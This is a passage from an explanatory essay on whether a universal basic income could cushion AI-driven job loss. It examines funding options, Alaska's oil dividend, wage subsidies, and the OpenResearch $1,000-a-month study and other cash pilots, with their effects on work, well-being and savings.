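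Altman does not say who would own the machines. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that the gains could go to a small elite. That elite would be easier to tax if it received most of the income. During Yang's campaign, American national income was a little over $16 trillion a year, and about 30 percent of it went to owners of assets. Funding Yang's dividend from the owners' income alone would have taken nearly 60 percent of it, on top of existing taxes. If automation doubled national income and raised the owners' share to 60 percent, the same dividend would take about 15 percent of their income.

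That would be quite affordable, but it could take a long time to reach that point. An economy growing 1.6 percent a year takes about 44 years to double, and one growing 6 percent takes about 12. The owners could also move profits abroad, or put off selling shares to avoid tax on the gains. In Pomerleau's model, taxing capital gains and dividends like wages brought in just $7 billion a year. A VAT is harder to avoid because it taxes what the owners spend in the country, but it also taxes everyone else's spending.

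The MIT researcher Andrew McAfee accepted that a "labor-light economy" might someday need something like UBI, but wrote in an October 2016 Times symposium that such an economy was "not here yet", according to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income. McAfee's view fits Altman's argument better than Stern's call for an immediate UBI does, because Altman relies on future abundance to fund the payments.

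The claim about the cost of living is weaker. *A Universal EITC* (Burman 2020) says that the typical worker's pay increases since the 1970s have all gone to increasingly expensive health insurance. Computers improved enormously in those decades without reversing that trend. AI may do more to lower medical costs, since it can take over some of the skilled work that makes medicine expensive. Housing costs are harder to lower, because machines can make building cheaper but cannot add land in the middle of San Francisco. Where cities restrict building, a payment to every tenant could partly end up as higher rent. People on $1,000 a month would spend much of it on housing, so cheaper software and electronics would not help them much.

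### Alaska's dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund, which it set up before it began paying residents a yearly dividend in 1982. According to the news site Blanquivioletas, the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) puts the 2025 dividend at $1,000, the amount Manjoo wanted to pay people every month.

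Alaska's Permanent Fund held $83 billion in 2025, about $113,000 per resident, and the dividend cost $685.3 million, less than 1 percent of the fund. According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), the fund also pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, so a bigger dividend leaves less for schools and health care. The legislature sets the amount, and since 2020 it has approved larger dividends in election years. In 2026 residents again got $1,000, plus $200 because war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, as Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent.

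Alaska shows that a government can share income from a publicly owned asset with nearly everyone for more than forty years, but its example is less encouraging about how large the payments can be. A national fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would need about $65 trillion to give every adult $12,000 a year, more than twice the country's GDP in 2024. A public stake in AI companies could start much smaller, but the checks would be smaller too, and Congress would face the same temptation to spend the money on something else.

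### Wage subsidies, wage insurance and shorter hours

Eduardo Porter preferred policies that support people through their jobs, and Burman's proposal is a large version of one. It would match wages dollar for dollar up to $10,000, so everyone who earned at least that much would receive $10,000, before income tax. The maximum would rise with GDP per person, so workers would share in growth even if their wages stagnated. Burman estimates that an 11 percent VAT would pay for this and a larger child credit. Pomerleau needed twice that rate for a UBI of $750 a month.

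Burman's first version costs less partly because it leaves out adults who have no earnings. Burman accepts this and sees a political advantage in it, citing a poll in which 87 percent of respondents supported work requirements for public assistance. The second version would match half of wages up to $14,000 and give every adult and child $2,000 a year, so a person without a job would get some money, but far too little to live on.

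Porter also favored wage insurance. If it covered half of lost wages, a worker who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. It pays nothing to workers who are still looking for a new job or to graduates who have never had one. Shorter hours could help those graduates indirectly. If ten people cut their week from 40 hours to 36, they would free up enough work for one more person, though the employer might buy software instead of hiring someone. The ten would also lose a tenth of their pay unless their hourly wage rose.

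Retraining is the usual suggestion for people who are out of work altogether. The Huffington Post's *As Robots Take Our Jobs, Guaranteed Income Might Ease the Pain* (2016) described the results of retraining as disappointing overall and noted that the United States spent only 0.1 percent of GDP on retraining and similar programs. Better programs could help if there are jobs to train for, but there are few in Manjoo's scenario.

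A negative income tax with the same 20 percent tax rate would pay a person with no job $12,000, the same as a UBI. Someone who earned $30,000 would get a check for $6,000, instead of a $12,000 check and a $6,000 tax bill. However, the government would need to know what people earn before it could pay them the right amount. Someone who lost a job in March might wait months for money that a UBI would already have paid them.

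## What people did when they were given $1,000 a month

About five weeks before Manjoo's column, Altman (2016) offered in *Basic Income* to fund a study of what people would do with a basic income. He wanted to know whether they would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. He also asked whether they would be happy, whether they would do more for society once they no longer feared going hungry, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received.

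Altman first considered paying people for five years and mixing people chosen at random with people who were "driven and talented" but came from poor backgrounds. Choosing driven people would have made basic income look more effective than it was, because they are more likely to create things with or without the money. The eventual study did not select people for drive or talent.

More than 1,000 people applied to run the project. In May 2016 Altman announced that the job had gone to Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science. She would start with a short pilot in Oakland, California, to work out how to choose people, pay them and collect data. The news site Inverse reported a plan to pay 30 to 50 residents $1,500 or $2,000 a month for a year. The pilot had ended by October 2017, and BIEN (2017) warned that it was not an experiment, since it only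 tested these procedures.

The main payments began in November 2020. By then the lab behind the project, YC Research, had changed its name to OpenResearch and separated from Y Combinator, though Altman sits on its board.

Published accounts of the funding differ slightly. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* lists $14 million from Altman, $15 million from Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, out of a total of $45 million. United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings* puts the combined contribution from Altman and OpenAI at more than $24 million, whereas Baggott (2024), in *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, attributes $24 million to OpenAI alone. These figures are consistent if OpenAI gave about $10 million and Baggott counted Altman's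 gift as the company's. Research grants, including some from the National Science Foundation, paid for the design and analysis.

Altman had said publicly that he expected a national basic income, so he was not a neutral sponsor. But university economists led the research, registered their analysis in advance and checked what people told them against government records. The results were also less favorable to basic income than a sponsor might have hoped.

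### How the experiment worked

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 adults aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Their household incomes in 2019 were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $29,900. For three years, 1,000 of them received a guaranteed income (not a UBI) of $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys.

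Two nonprofits handed out the money. Most participants joined after getting a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, and everyone received $50 at first. Then a random draw gave each person a one in three chance of getting $1,000 a month instead. A random draw makes two large groups alike on average, even in ways that no survey measures. If people had chosen their own group, the ambitious or the desperate might have ended up in one of them, and nobody could have separated the effect of the money from the effect of those traits. Both groups also lived through the same pandemic and recovery, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance comes from the money.

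Economists expect such payments to reduce work through the income effect. A recipient who earns $15 an hour still earns $15 for an extra hour, but needs the money less and may prefer the hour off. Means-tested benefits give recipients another reason to work less. If a benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the extra hour brings in only $7.50. OpenResearch's payments did not shrink as recipients earned more. Illinois passed a law so that recipients there would not lose food assistance and several other benefits, while Texas protected fewer programs.

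Earlier American experiments on the negative income tax had mixed the two reasons together. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”* (Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues), the researchers' advance plan, cites estimates from those experiments, held from 1968 to 1980, that men worked 5 to 8 percent fewer hours and married women with children 17 to 21 percent fewer. Many participants had dropped out or misreported their incomes, which is one reason the researchers wanted a new trial.

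### Less work and more leisure

The table gives the main results from the January 2026 revision by Vivalt and colleagues. Income excludes the payments, and the averages give most weight to 2023.

| | Control group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's income, per year | $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Household income, per year | $48,200 | −$3,200 |
| Share of participants with a job | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
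| Participant's working hours, per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Hours of participant and partner together, per week | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | +0.8 months |

The negative figures show how recipients differed from the control group, not how they changed over time. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, and both groups had much higher incomes by the end of the study than in 2019, but recipients' incomes rose less.

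Recipients got $12,000 a year and the control group got $600, a difference of $11,400. Recipients gave up $1,800 a year of other income, or about 16 cents for each extra dollar they received. Whole households gave up $3,200, or 28 cents per extra dollar, so they were still about $8,200 a year better off.

The $1,800 figure is approximate. When the researchers asked people for their total income, the drop was $2,400. When they added up earnings from each job and other income, it was $1,400. According to Baggott, the first version of the paper, from 2024, put the fall in earnings at $1,500. Surveys showed employment falling by 2.3 percentage points, while state payroll records showed a fall of 6.6, perhaps partly because the records miss much contract and gig work. The 4.1-point figure pools the two. All these estimates show declines, but none is precise.

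A reduction of 1.3 hours a week adds up to eight or nine working days a year. Most of it came from people who had no job at all rather than from people who shortened their week, and it mostly involved main jobs rather than second or third ones. Many low-paid jobs don't let people choose their hours. Before the payments started, 44 percent of participants with jobs wanted to work either more or less than they did.

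Participants recorded their days in a phone app, and the largest increase was in leisure. Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, describes a single father who immediately asked his boss at a restaurant for shorter hours so he could be with his four-year-old son. His choice was not typical, as the diaries ruled out even small average increases in time spent on child care, job searches or self-improvement.

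Altman had asked whether people would create new things. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to have an idea for a business, but they were not measurably more likely to start one. The increase could still be as large as 2.5 percentage points, and the estimate grew over the three years. The businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block. Recipients as a group did not get significantly more education, though those in their twenties may have studied a little more. The averages don't show the artists, scholars and entrepreneurs of Manjoo's column, although $1,000 a month for three years is modest support for starting any of these careers.

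The findings on job quality count against the argument that a basic income gives workers the power to refuse bad jobs. The researchers asked 35 questions about pay, benefits, training, stability and treatment at work, and found no improvement. Average wages were 13 cents an hour lower among recipients, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. One woman in Ludden's report took a pay cut for a job with better prospects and later earned close to $100,000 a year, but such cases were rare. Still, the argument is partly about how employers behave when all their workers can afford to quit. Employers in Dallas and Chicago didn't have to raise pay when only a few of their applicants had an extra $1,000 a month.

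### Happiness, health and savings

Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year. By the second year the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end of the study it had disappeared. If the study had lasted only one year, the answer to Altman's question about happiness would have been yes.

Vivalt and colleagues report similar results from the companion papers on health and household finances. Stress, mental health and access to food improved early, but the improvements faded. Physical health did not improve, even in biological measurements, which included blood samples from some participants, according to Governing's *If AI Puts Everyone Out of Work, Is UBI the Solution*. People felt better about their finances for a while, but their net worth didn't change substantially and they were no less likely to fall behind on debts. Another companion paper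 found that parents spent more on their children, but this didn't have much effect on the children's schooling.

The researchers are not sure why the early gains faded. People may get used to a higher income, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. The money also led to some new costs, since several recipients bought cars that then broke down. The fading counts against the expectation that a monthly payment will make people content for life.

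Most of the money went to ordinary spending. Reported household expenses rose by $284 a month, about 30 percent of the extra payment, and the true increase was probably larger because people forget purchases in surveys. Eva Vivalt told Baggott that perhaps 1 percent of the money went to things like gambling, tobacco and alcohol. Recipients were more likely to move to another labor market, but the jobs there weren't noticeably better.

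Altman's last question was whether recipients would create more value than they received. They didn't in market terms, since they earned less than the control group. But the government lost only about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out, because people with low earnings pay little tax on them.

### Why other pilots seem to disagree

In 2025 Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a coalition that funds pilots, announced that twenty studies showed increased employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) helps explain how the coalition could say this when payments had reduced work in Texas and Illinois. Corinth and Mayhew, economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid more than 40,000 people a total of $481 million. Only 30 of these pilots both assigned people at random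 and published results on employment.

Across those 30 pilots, the share of people with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver. In the four pilots with more than 500 recipients each, the share fell by an average of 3.2 points.

| Pilot | Recipients | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|
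| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | −5 points |

The average rise of 0.8 points gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as the one in Los Angeles, which had 3,202. When the 30 results are weighted by number of recipients, the average is a fall of about 0.4 points.

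The results of small pilots also vary widely by chance. The median pilot had 151 recipients and 175 people in its control group. If about half of them work and the money has no effect, the two groups' employment rates will still often differ by several percentage points, and in one trial out of twenty by more than about 11. A pilot of that size is unlikely to detect a real fall of 4 points. The margin of error in the OpenResearch study was a little over 3 points.

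Dropout can distort results more than chance does, because adding people doesn't correct it. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients, 50 of whom have jobs, and the payment makes no difference. If 20 of the jobless recipients stop answering surveys, 50 of the remaining 80 have jobs, so employment appears to be 62.5 percent. If nobody drops out of the control group, the payment appears to have raised employment by 12.5 points. Dropout could just as easily make the payment appear to lower employment, if busy workers are the ones who stop replying. Average dropout was 37 percent in the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it. In OpenResearch's study, 96 percent of participants were still answering the main survey near the end.

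BIG:LEAP had 3,202 recipients, but it lost 55 percent of its original sample, so its results are less reliable than its size suggests. The OpenResearch result deserves the most weight because the study was large, few participants dropped out, and it used payroll records. It also fits most earlier research. In the four large pilots, a 10 percent rise in income reduced employment by about 1.8 percent on average, toward the high end of the range economists have found elsewhere.

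### Lost work or wider choice

Vivalt and colleagues wrote that their results "provide support for both sides" of the debate over cash payments. The two sides disagree about what an hour off work is worth and who should pay for it, so both can accept the same results.

Michael Strain, an economist at AEI and an adviser to OpenResearch, told Ludden that a system in which poor people contribute to society through work is more promising than one in which they "just get a check from the government". He worries that permanent payments would worsen the long decline in employment among some groups, and prefers to top up low wages. The missing benefits support his case more than the lost hours do. If recipients had used their time to train or find better jobs, they might have made up for the lost work later, but there is little sign of that so far.

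Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, complains that the press took the study to confirm negative stereotypes about poor people. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) emphasizes flexibility and "increased agency", but acknowledges that cash alone can't cure chronic illness or make housing and child care affordable. Baggott gives the example of Maggie, a mother of eight who drove a school bus and also worked with disabled adults. The average reduction in work would give her only enough time to watch most of a movie each week. Vivalt thinks people who choose leisure are showing what they prefer.

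That is a good reason to count the time off as a benefit to recipients, but it doesn't oblige taxpayers to pay for it. The answer also depends on when the payments start. While employers still need people, less work means less output and less tax revenue. In the economy Manjoo described, where machines do most of the work, the country loses little when someone leaves the labor market, and a scarce job opens up for somebody else. The fall in employment is therefore a better argument against starting a UBI now than against having one ready for mass unemployment. The fading gains in well-being are more worrying for Manjoo's future, in which many people would have the payment but no job.

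### What a three-year payment cannot test

Recipients knew from the start that the money would stop after 36 payments. A 30-year-old with a decent job would be rash to quit for that, but might quit for a payment that lasted for life. But some people may have taken time off because the chance wouldn't last. The deadline evidently mattered, since recipients looked harder for work in the final year and the gap in employment narrowed toward the end. As Corinth and Mayhew point out, a permanent payment could also change what young people study and what their neighbors think of not working, and such changes could take decades.

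The study also left out most of the people a UBI would cover. Nobody was over 40 when it began, so it can't show how many people in their late fifties would retire early. Nobody was rich, and households on disability benefits could not take part. Within the sample, people above the poverty line seem to have cut their earnings more than people below it, so the average effect in this low-income group may not apply to everyone else.

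Alaska's dividend is permanent and universal, but it is too small to let many people quit their jobs. One study of it found no effect on employment, and another found a moderate reduction.

Donors funded the OpenResearch payments, but a national program would need trillions of dollars, mostly from taxes. Under the flat 20 percent tax from the earlier example, a worker on $15 an hour would keep $12 before other taxes. That would give people another reason to work less, which the experiment deliberately excluded. But people who paid more in tax than they received would be poorer, and the income effect would push them to work more. The study measured only the effect of receiving the payments, so its figure of 16 cents on the dollar can't be used as a forecast for a whole country.

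A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties were also too few to affect local rents, prices or wages. If every tenant in Chicago had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents.

The hardest situation to test is the one that prompted Manjoo's column, a shortage of jobs. Hiring was strong for most of the study, so recipients who wanted a job usually had some hope of finding one. Their households had an average of about $45,000 a year from other sources during the study, so the $12,000 a year seldom had to replace other income. In a country short of jobs, the main question would be how people live for years on $12,000 and no wage, rather than how many choose to work less. None of the 30 pilots put a whole community in that position.
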